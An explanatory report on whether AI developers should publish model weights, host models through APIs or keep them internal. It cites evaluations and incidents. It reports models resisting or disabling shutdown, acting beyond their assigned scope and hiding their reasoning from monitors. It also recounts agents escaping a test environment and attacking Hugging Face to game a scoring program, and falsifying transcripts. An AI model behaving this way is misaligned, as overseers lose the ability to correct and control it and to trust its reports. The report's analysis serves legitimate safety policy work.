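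DeepSeek's method rates Heron L1 in two areas, L2 for loss of control and L3 for cyberattacks. The L3 rating determines what happens to the weights, and neither Heron's average score nor its hosted version would show a reason to hold them back. The company could still host Heron, filtering cyber requests and monitoring for abuse, if it approved the model for hosting.

To publish the weights, DeepSeek would have to document that Heron stays well short of a red line even without filters. This would be hard to argue for a model that matches the best closed models, unless the test tasks were much easier than real attacks. If the argument failed, DeepSeek could delay the release, release a different version or restrict particular abilities, according to Inc. Russia.

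If Heron instead completed 65 tasks without filters and reached 72 only after further training, DeepSeek's test would place it in L2, because the test, as ChinaTechNews describes it, removes external guardrails but does not involve retraining. An attacker could still train the model to reach 72. Assigning the tier based on the worst-case score would be a simple but expensive fix.

A model's tier can also change as other companies release new models. If another company publishes a model that completes 75 tasks, and closed models have meanwhile reached 80, Heron drops to L1 for cyberattacks even though Heron itself hasn't changed. This makes sense as a judgement of marginal risk, but it also means that one reckless release loosens the rules for everyone who uses this method.

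### Green, yellow and red zones

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the model developer Z.AI propose a less mechanical method in the framework by Tse and colleagues. The developer would consider together where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do at worst, and how well society could withstand the harm. The developer can release the weights of a model in the green zone because the risk is broadly acceptable even if others alter the model. It restricts or stages the release in the yellow zone, and suspends the release and re-evaluates in the red zone.

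Because the framework takes society's resilience into account, a model that is unacceptable to release this year can become acceptable once defences improve. DeepSeek's tiers also relax over time, but they do so when rival models improve, whether or not anyone is better protected. The framework's approach is better on this point but vaguer, since a developer that wants to publish can always take an optimistic view of society's resilience.

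Heron would be yellow at best. For yellow models, Tse and colleagues recommend intermediate channels, such as giving vetted researchers access or hosting the model while the developer evaluates whether to release the weights.

Z.AI, for example, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026. It cited the risk that people would use the model's abilities for harm as well as good, and first had vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then offered broader access and an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. This is the company's own account, and it does not include what finding would have stopped the release, so it is hard to tell whether Z.AI used each stage to decide whether to continue or was following a schedule.

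If a model like Heron is released in stages, security partners could use it to find software flaws and get them fixed before attackers have the weights. Once installed, those fixes would still work after the weights are released. The same delay would help much less against a biological threat, because those defences take far longer to build.

### Loss of control and the shutdown tests

DeepSeek counts loss of control among its four areas, while Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* argues instead that the risk from open models is at least as severe as the risk from models inside AI companies, and far harder to mitigate because nobody has a workable plan for systems that anyone anywhere can run.

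About a week before DeepSeek's policy appeared, Concordia AI reported that, in its test, a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. According to ChinaTechNews, it did so 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Anyone running downloaded weights starts from the 40% rate unless they add their own guardrails. For this behaviour, at least, publishing weights does seem to increase the risk, which is in some tension with the framework that Concordia co-wrote.

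Still, editing a script in a test is very different from escaping human control. ynet's *גם בסין מתחילים לדאוג*, which identifies the model as V4 Pro, reports that Concordia found it had only limited abilities to self-replicate and deceive. If a model resists shutdown but can't copy itself elsewhere, its operator can turn off the machine. The hosted version's 12% figure isn't reassuring either. ynet also says that DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation, which is to the company's credit but makes Concordia a less independent tester.

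In a separate test in October, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, found a similar problem in another DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. The group ran 34 evaluations through the public API, without funding or special access from DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

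The two groups tested different models in different ways, so it means little that 39% and 40% are close. Fangcun's result suggests a simple precaution. Anyone who runs a model can instruct it to allow shutdown, although a developer that has published the weights can't make them do so. Fangcun also cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so the 2% may be too optimistic.

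### How durable protections inside the weights are

A developer can also build protections into the model itself by training it to refuse harmful requests, trying to remove dangerous knowledge after training, or keeping that knowledge out of the training data. Keeping it out of the training data has held up best so far.

Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of further training can undo a model's refusals, and that removing safeguards adds more dangerous capability in larger models. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards were brittle when tested with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism.

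Attempts to remove knowledge after training, known as *unlearning*, have tended to hide it instead. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods. Researchers are also developing *tamper-resistant* training, which aims to make removing a safeguard take nearly as much work as retraining the model. This approach is promising, but nobody has made it robust, and some tests have led reviewers to overrate how durable such safeguards are.

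Filtering the training data works differently, because further training can't revive something the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), one of the studies Tse and colleagues cite, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as protections added after training could withstand, and performed no worse on unrelated tasks.

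The filtered models are small by current standards, and they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. A model that reasons well may not need to have memorised much. Researchers also don't yet know which training content produces which capabilities, so a developer can't be sure what to filter.

That last problem is probably worst for cyberattacks. A developer can cut specialised virology from the training data and still have a good general assistant. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as fixing it, and a model without that knowledge would be a poor programmer.

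Another problem is that filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help a developer that already has a finished model unless the developer trains a new one. Some researchers are trying to confine selected capabilities to separate modules that a developer could withhold at release, but they have shown this only at small scale.

Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber capabilities, according to Actualno. Heron's developer could do the same, but it should repeat the worst-case test on the restricted version. If further training raises the score from 40 back to 72, the restriction barely hinders the attackers who matter most.

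### The case for openness and the objections to it

Open weights allow a kind of scrutiny that no audit contract provides. The evaluators in the previous section had to negotiate what they could examine and publish. Researchers with the weights don't need permission, can't lose access because of an unwelcome finding, and can check each other's results. Far more researchers can study the model than any company would accept as auditors. They can also attack it with the same public tools that criminals would use, which makes their tests more realistic.

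Open weights also help defenders. A security team can run an open model on its own machines, adapt it to its systems and use it to find flaws or respond to an attack. It doesn't have to wait for a vendor to decide whether its requests look suspicious, and it can keep working if a hosted service fails or changes its terms.

The broadest argument for releasing the weights is that it spreads power. If the best models exist only on a few companies' servers, those companies decide who may use them, for what, at what price and in which countries. Open weights let others compete, adapt models to languages that large companies neglect, and help decide how people should use AI.

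Keeping weights closed may not add much safety. Özcan and colleagues observe that open models catch up with closed ones within a few months. If so, a developer that withholds its model gives up all these benefits for a short delay. According to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk.

These arguments became a political dispute in 2026. KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race* reports that the Trump administration floated a ban on Chinese open-weight models after DeepSeek released V4 Pro, and that American technology companies large and small protested against restricting open models from any country. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* points out that China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights. The article infers from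 the government's inaction that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

There are good replies to the argument from delay. A few months is a long time in computer security, where defenders can use it to find and patch flaws. Open models follow closely because developers keep choosing to publish them, so each developer's decision affects the length of the delay. And nobody can reverse a release that goes wrong. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and the model kept circulating after it was eventually withdrawn.

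Releasing the weights does help defenders, but only under certain conditions. Attackers get the model on the same day, and a defender who finds a flaw still has to get everyone to install the fix. Tse and colleagues accept that openness lowers the net risk only if defences improve faster than attackers gain from it. Flaws in a popular open model can also spread to every product built on it.

The decision therefore depends largely on which benefits need fully public weights. Vetted access can give security teams a capable model, and controlled downloads can let researchers study its internals. Tse and colleagues say that such channels preserve many of the benefits of openness. But these channels do little to reduce concentrated power, because the developer still chooses whom to admit and can reverse its decisions. So reducing concentrated power is the strongest reason to publish weights in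 full, while the needs of research and defence often support narrower access.

A developer that withholds weights on safety grounds should offer those narrower forms of access. Otherwise it asks the public to accept the drawbacks of secrecy without the available protection in return.

### Whether open weights make safety easier to verify

Open weights make the published file easier to examine, but many people will use a different version of the model. They will fine-tune it, combine it with other models, compress it to run on cheaper hardware or download a copy that a stranger has altered. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that a developer has to consider the range of possible variants before release.

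Testing every variant of an open-weight model isn't practical. If a model has 1,000 public variants and each takes a week to test properly, one team would need about 19 years. The team could start with the most popular ones, but it would miss those that people keep private, which presumably include the most dangerous.

Some findings about the original model still apply to its variants. Every variant starts from the same weights, so evaluators can learn a lot about what the variants could do from a thorough worst-case test of the original. They learn much less about what the variants will refuse to do or how they will behave when unobserved, because further training changes these things most easily. Open weights therefore help outsiders estimate the most harm a model could do, but help them much less to establish how safely people are using it.

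After release, developers can look for problems only indirectly. They can watch for abuse of similar hosted models, check the variants that appear on sites such as Hugging Face and ModelScope, and use identifying marks in the weights to help trace copies, although people can remove the marks with some effort. The sites can require identification or take down a variant, but people often upload altered versions without the original usage restrictions. A company that builds a product on a fine-tuned open model should therefore test that exact version, even if the original developer tested its own carefully.

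## Deciding whether to serve the model through an API

A developer that hosts its model can monitor, limit, patch and withdraw it, which it could not do after publishing the weights. This control is most useful when safety is uncertain, because the developer can correct a wrong judgement after launch. But it has to notice the mistake first, and whether it does depends largely on decisions it made before launch.

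### The precedents of GPT-2 and GPT-3

The argument for hosting dates from 2019 and 2020. In a comment to the US government on open weights, OpenAI (2024) said that its 2019 model GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and that it hadn't known whether people would use the model for things like phishing emails. So it published a small version first and larger ones later, looking for misuse after each stage. It saw no significant misuse and eventually published the full weights.

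In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3, which was much more capable than GPT-2, only through an API. It said at the time that the income would help pay for its research and that it could respond to misuse more easily if it could still adjust access. A company that earns money from hosting has a motive to conclude that hosting is safer, but the point about misuse holds regardless.

A developer that hosts its own model can find and stop some misuse. OpenAI, working with Microsoft, found state-linked groups using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks, and disrupted their operations. OpenAI pointed out that those groups could have run published weights on their own hardware without contacting the developer. The case doesn't show how much misuse OpenAI missed, or whether the groups switched to another model.

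### Who gets access, and to what

The first decision is who may use the model. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Toh and Jain propose that access should be narrower and more conditional the more capable, autonomous and potentially harmful a system is. Companies already use similar tiers. According to Claw Times, OpenAI had three for cybersecurity work in May 2026. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders got a version whose safeguards interfered less with jobs such as analysing malware. The most permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, went to defenders of critical infrastructure and would help with penetration testing, in which a security team breaks into a system with its owner's permission.

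Tiered access is only as reliable as the **identity checks** between tiers. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which gives selected defenders early access to Google's models, sets unusually specific conditions. Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Each user must log in individually, using a phishing-resistant method. The organisation may give access only to its own security teams, must track what those employees do, and may not share or resell access.

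The background check is meant to catch dishonest applicants, the login rules to guard against stolen accounts, and the tracking to detect employees who misuse their access. None of these conditions controls what happens to an answer after a user receives it.

Next, the developer decides **which capabilities to switch off**. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable, the general version, has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos.

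The safeguards can also make the model less useful to legitimate users. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards intervening. The gap is small, but Anthropic measured it itself, and it is an average over many tasks, so a virologist could see a much larger drop.

Anthropic's default **logging** policy requires customers to let it keep Mythos data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. Some customers have no-retention agreements, under which Anthropic keeps nothing. This is often a sensible precaution for a company that handles other people's secrets. Anthropic is building a system that would run the monitoring on records stored by the customer. Until it is ready, eligible security customers who already have a no-retention agreement can keep it for Mythos 5.2. These customers have access to Anthropic's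 strongest cyber capabilities, but if Anthropic later suspects one of them of misuse, it will have no stored conversations to review.

The last decision is **what would trigger withdrawal**. A host can withhold one answer, suspend an account, switch off a function or take down the whole model. It should write down the triggers before launch, because withdrawal is easier to put off once customers depend on the model.

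A hosted model can also become unavailable for reasons outside the developer's control. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time in 2026, and the company restored it to a set of US organisations after the government lifted export controls and approved their access. A customer that relies on a hosted model therefore needs a fallback, even if it fully trusts the developer.

The developer of Heron, the invented model that completes 72 of 100 cyberattack tasks without filters, might make these choices:

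| Decision | General customers | Verified security teams |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Working email address and payment method | Background check on the organisation; individual logins for named staff |
| Switched off | Writing working attacks; probing other people's systems | Attacks on systems the customer has no permission to test |
| Records | All conversations for 30 days | The same, plus which employee sent each request |
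| Suspend the account if | Review confirms repeated attempts at misuse | Anyone outside the named team gains access |
| Withdraw cyber functions if | A general method of bypassing the filters stays unfixed for 24 hours | The developer can no longer tell which customers are using them |

The numbers in such a plan are debatable. Having them in writing at least lets an auditor check whether the developer followed them.

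### How company frameworks tie access to capability

The largest developers have general rules for how much protection a model needs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies, all of which include safeguards on deployment. Nine also include conditions for halting deployment plans. Most require stronger protection once a model reaches a defined capability threshold.

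OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such thresholds. A model is **High** if it could significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise that risk before it deploys the model. A model is **Critical** if it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

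In biology, OpenAI decides whether a model is High by comparing it with the tools people had in 2021. This avoids a problem with the marginal comparisons in DeepSeek's policy, where one company's reckless release can loosen the rules for others. A model that helps a novice make a known biological weapon is High under OpenAI's definition even if rival models can do the same. But the label is a poor guide to how much harm withholding that particular model would prevent.

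Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, similarly identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without additional protection.

These rules have changed a lot, and some changes have loosened them. In 2024, OpenAI said that it would not deploy a model rated High or Critical risk unless protections brought the risk down to Medium, and that it would not train a Critical one. Its newer framework allows OpenAI to deploy and train such models with sufficient safeguards. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules again, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

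Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once worked in much the same way, with each capability threshold requiring a set of safeguards. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, relies more on published risk reports and safety roadmaps. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Customers therefore can't rely on the policy to guarantee that Anthropic will always wait until its safeguards are ready.

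A threshold also doesn't specify who should get access. "Sufficiently minimise" could mean strong filters for everyone or weak filters for 50 trusted companies. Developers have made this choice differently in their 2026 releases.

### Four restricted releases in 2026

Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April. It said the model was "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting software flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not offering for sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders a head start. An outside summary of the model card, also titled *Project Glasswing*, reports that Anthropic's classifiers monitored these partners' use for misuse but did not block anything.

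METR tested how long a task an early version could complete, which measures capability but provides little evidence about safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June. That is a strong argument for giving defenders access, though finding a flaw is only the first step towards fixing it.

Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations that met its security requirements. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that Anthropic told customers models this capable needed stronger cyber safeguards before general release. This eventually led to the Fable models. Anthropic still offers the less restricted Mythos line only to vetted organisations, which can now apply through standing programmes for security teams and life scientists.

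GPT-5.6 began as a limited preview on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the first group of participants at around 20 organisations. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was restricting access at the US government's request and had shared the participants' names with the government. The government may have had a larger role than this suggests. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

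OpenAI judged that the flagship version, Sol, was below the Critical level for cyberattacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI still wanted a phased release, because its tests couldn't cover every way people might combine the model with other tools.

Outside experts tried to get past the safeguards, and OpenAI also ran an automated search for *universal jailbreaks*, prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. The search used over 700,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, which would take a single chip about 80 years. This is a serious effort, but readers learn only how much computing the search used. They also need to know what it found and how long the fixes lasted. OpenAI planned to open the models to everyone within weeks.

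**GPT-6 Astra** did reach Critical, as OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days. It restricted the functions that had caused the concern, so the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, and OpenAI planned to widen that access through its Daybreak programme. Anthropic's later comparison of models lists a separate GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI has since shelved the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

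The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release with the cyber filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. OpenAI's access rules were designed mainly to prevent misuse by customers, but here the customer had done nothing wrong.

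On 30 September, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to trusted defenders in the Fairwind Program but withheld it from the public. The Indian Express's *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* quotes the company as saying that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary early-access process and would use testers' feedback to adjust its guardrails. Google released the model to developers and businesses worldwide on 13 October, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*. Google also said it would admit hundreds more partners to Fairwind, whose partners get a version without cyber guardrails.

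Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent external tests on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also covers how Google monitors accounts after launch.

Thirteen days is long enough to find out whether filters annoy legitimate users and to fix some obvious gaps, but defenders need far longer to repair the world's software. The Mythos partners had months, so the claim that defenders got a head start is more convincing for Mythos than for Argon. Still, Google kept the unguarded version restricted, so defenders keep their advantage after the guarded version is released to everyone, as long as the guardrails hold.

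In all four cases, the restriction was mainly about people misusing the model's cyber abilities. Checking customers makes sense for that problem, but it helps much less when the model itself might misbehave with an honest customer.

### What monitoring catches

Hosts use several layers of monitoring because a single filter can flag far more innocent requests than real attempts at misuse. In an invented example, a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are serious attempts at misuse. Its filter catches 95% of these attempts and wrongly flags one innocent request in 1,000. Every day it flags 95 real attempts and about 100,000 innocent requests, so only about one flag in 1,050 is correct. If the host blocked every flagged request, it would mostly block customers doing ordinary work.

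OpenAI uses a second check for GPT-5.6. In higher-risk cases, generation may pause while a larger model reads the whole conversation, and the service withholds the answer if the larger model judges that it breaks the rules. Suppose this reviewer confirms 95% of the real attempts and wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent requests. That leaves about 90 real attempts and 1,000 innocent requests, or one real attempt in 12, which is a short enough list for people to investigate.

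OpenAI then looks across an account's conversations. A single question about a software flaw could come from an attacker or from someone trying to fix it, but 300 related questions make it easier to tell which. An attacker can spread the questions over many accounts, which is one reason to check identities.

The layers are weaker than this arithmetic suggests if they fail on the same prompts. A prompt that gets past the filter by disguising an attack as a school exercise may get past the larger model for the same reason. Automated testing helps because it can search for prompts that defeat every layer at once. OpenAI says that no single safeguard is enough against a determined attacker, and it has a process for fixing new jailbreaks as they appear.

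Hosting doesn't fully prevent customers from changing the model, either, because some developers let them fine-tune it through the API. Toh and Jain cite researchers who used a fine-tuning API to remove a closed model's safety training. A host that monitors for this can detect it and cut off the customer, which it couldn't do if the weights were published.

### Flaws that monitoring misses

Misuse usually leaves a trace in the API logs because someone has to ask for something harmful, but a hidden flaw in the model may not. If a model occasionally writes code with a subtle security hole, the request is innocent, the answer looks competent and the customer is satisfied, so nothing in the logs stands out until someone exploits the hole.

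The unrequested attacks in the Astra tests would be easier to notice, because breaking into a system is conspicuous. But a host would have to monitor how the model used its tools, and checks on the customer's identity and prompts wouldn't help.

Hosts can also monitor the model's written reasoning, which is useful as long as the model doesn't disguise it. As one measure of this, *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that in OpenAI's tests, Sol could shape its reasoning as instructed in 1.3% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Both rates are low, so the reasoning is probably still informative, but the threefold rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol is a reason to keep measuring.

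For flaws of this kind, serving the model through an API is still better than releasing its weights. The host can collect evidence from real work, which is less likely than an evaluation to look like a test, and act on what it finds. But it shouldn't treat a month without signs of the flaw as proof that the flaw is absent.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy much of what a hosted model does without stealing its weights. It sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is called *distillation*, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

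Collecting a model's answers through an API can be cheap for a competitor. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30 per million output tokens at launch, so a million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or two billion tokens, would have cost $60,000. If the competitor splits the work among 1,000 accounts over 100 days, each account asks only ten questions a day and looks like a normal customer.

A copy that a competitor trains on the API's answers will usually be worse than the original. If the original refuses to write cyberattacks, the copy will have few examples of them to learn from directly. But general programming skill also makes a model better at cyberattacks, and the copy doesn't come with the original's filters or monitoring. If the competitor publishes the copy's weights, nobody can withdraw them.

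A host can limit how much each customer uses, look for accounts that behave alike, and hide the model's full reasoning, which is especially useful for training copies. Each of these measures also inconveniences honest customers, including researchers who need many answers to test the model. So hosting delays the spread of a model's abilities and may weaken the copies, but a developer shouldn't assume that abilities it offers to everyone will stay on its servers.

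### Auditing a service that keeps changing

An audit of a hosted service can quickly go out of date. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* includes a card for Gemini 3.5 Flash dated 19 May 2026, followed by cards for versions 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 dated 21 July, 13 August and 2 September. An eight-week audit of version 3.6 that started on the date of its card would have finished in mid-September, after two newer versions had appeared. These dates don't reflect any changes too small to get a new version number.

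Repeating the whole audit for every change would be impractical, and freezing the service would leave known flaws unfixed. A reasonable compromise is to agree in advance which changes require new tests. A new model, a new tool or a looser filter should require them, but a correction to the billing page shouldn't. The developer could also keep the audited version available for customers who need it, as long as it still fixes urgent flaws and tells those customers what it changed.

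### Whom restricted access favours

The obvious objection to vetted access is that it gives the best tools to organisations that are already powerful. Project Glasswing's list of launch partners supports this objection, since apart from Anthropic itself it consisted of ten large companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and one nonprofit, the Linux Foundation. Google asks applicants to Fairwind to go through their Google Cloud account team, which encourages defenders who aren't customers to become customers.

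Developers answer that these organisations maintain software that billions of people use. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a village school benefits without having access to Mythos. They also intend the restriction to be temporary. Glasswing grew from about 50 partners to around 200 in two months, and the public later got Fable. Google DeepMind says its programme prioritises governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services because they protect people who depend on them.

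Giving launch partners early access to look for flaws works well for widely shared software. It works poorly for a small hospital with its own badly written booking system, because no launch partner will look for flaws there. It also doesn't address the commercial advantage partners may gain from using a better model months before their competitors.

OpenAI made part of the objection itself when it said that the government-controlled preview of GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and international partners who needed them, and should not become the long-term default. Toh and Jain would still have public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set the rules for access, because a developer deciding alone has a commercial interest in whom it admits. But a government also has its own interests, and foreign customers would have little reason to trust a government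 that approved users case by case.

Published criteria would help whoever decides. Small applicants could see what they have to prove, and outsiders could check whether large applicants had met the criteria. Developers could also reserve places for maintainers of small but widely used software and pay for the security checks that these applicants can't afford. Without such measures, an applicant that meets every safety condition can still lose out to one with closer business ties to the developer.

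## Deciding whether to keep the model inside the company

A developer can avoid the public risks of open weights and of an API by keeping the model for its own staff. This is sometimes the cautious choice, but staff often let a model do things that no customer could let it do, so a model that isn't safe enough to sell may also be unsafe to use internally.

### What a company gains by holding a model back

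Keeping a model inside the company prevents the public from misusing it, unless someone steals the weights. It also gives the developer time to study the model, including on real work. The company can still use the model in its own research and share the results with the public. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reports that one of Anthropic's mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem unsolved for more than 150 years, with the help of a Claude model that the company hasn't released.

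The clearest recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved its planned October release in September 2026 after internal tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users.

Vetting customers would not have solved OpenAI's problem, because both faults affect honest users. For example, an honest user might ask a model to tidy one folder and find that it has changed files elsewhere.

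OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, but the evidence on whether the extra time fixed the faults is mixed. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model behaved about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of recognising tests. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether the new model improved on the shelved version.

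A company that decides not to release a model also has to decide whether employees should keep using it. A model that takes unauthorised actions could do more damage on the company's own network than in a customer's chat window.

### Why internal use has risks of its own

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI employees can let internal models use the internet, Slack, company code and internal infrastructure, and that OpenAI accepts that this raises the risk.

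Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model that completes 72 of 100 cyberattack tasks, doesn't host it for customers but uses it to repair the company's own software. Outside attackers can no longer ask Heron for help. But a model that is good at breaking into systems now has a login on the company's network and permission to change the company's code, access that a human attacker might spend weeks trying to get. If the same network holds Heron's weights or the tools for training its successor, a mistake by Heron could do much more harm than a bad answer to a customer.

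Apollo Research set out the general argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors* in 2025. The paper notes that the most advanced systems are first used inside the companies that build them, where hardly any rules applied, and describes two dangers. A company might use a model with hidden faults to automate its AI research, and the model could pass those faults on to its successors while people check less and less of the work. Or the model might work as intended, and the company could pull far ahead of everyone else without outsiders noticing, leaving a few people with a great deal of unchecked power.

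Apollo was writing mostly about the future, but some of what it described is already happening. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rated "High" for AI self-improvement, and OpenAI's employees have been using it too. The rating describes what the model can do and isn't evidence that any model has tried to corrupt its successor's training.

Millions of customers can notice and complain about a problem with a public model, but only the company's staff and any embedded evaluators it lets in can notice one with an internal model. OpenAI's models can read the company's internal Slack if an employee lets them, but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of OpenAI's outside assessors can.

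### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. The most active was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

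OpenAI had launched the models as agents, programs that use tools and work through a task by themselves, and meant each one to work separately from the others. The agents found they could leave notes for one another through an internal service for installing software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

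Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. Many had been given impossible test tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

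Some agents noted in their reasoning that they had gone beyond their task but continued. Others refused to take part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined in. If there were 20,000, the attackers made up 3.5%, and someone reading 20 randomly chosen runs would have had about an even chance of seeing no attacker (0.965^20 ≈ 0.49).

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to the cyber tests, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the software service until it failed. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new message board. OpenAI didn't connect the break-in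 to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

Stronger barriers would have helped, but people already had warnings they didn't understand or act on. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

OpenAI had also left off safeguards it uses for customers, partly to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that its standard ChatGPT set-up could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. It also says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had already improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

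Training probably also contributed. The research model was trained when agents could use an earlier message board and reach the internet, and unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs that produced it. A model can therefore learn habits from a gap in containment and repeat them in later tests.

METR's findings have limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand long transcripts, and didn't check OpenAI's account of its own response. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. ITPro reports that California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control".

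The incident happened during testing, before employees had started using the research model for their work. That makes it more worrying for a company that plans to hold a model back to study it, because here studying the model caused the harm.

### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, Axios published Mills' account of a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The account relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so readers can't tell how many employees share the views it reports or how much each source had seen.

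The sources told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. People at the companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Some think the safety problems can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models.

Sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. OpenAI has reported some evidence that supports this: GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some of its tests. But outsiders can't check what the unreleased models do.

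An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic may hold back even if doing so hurts the company.

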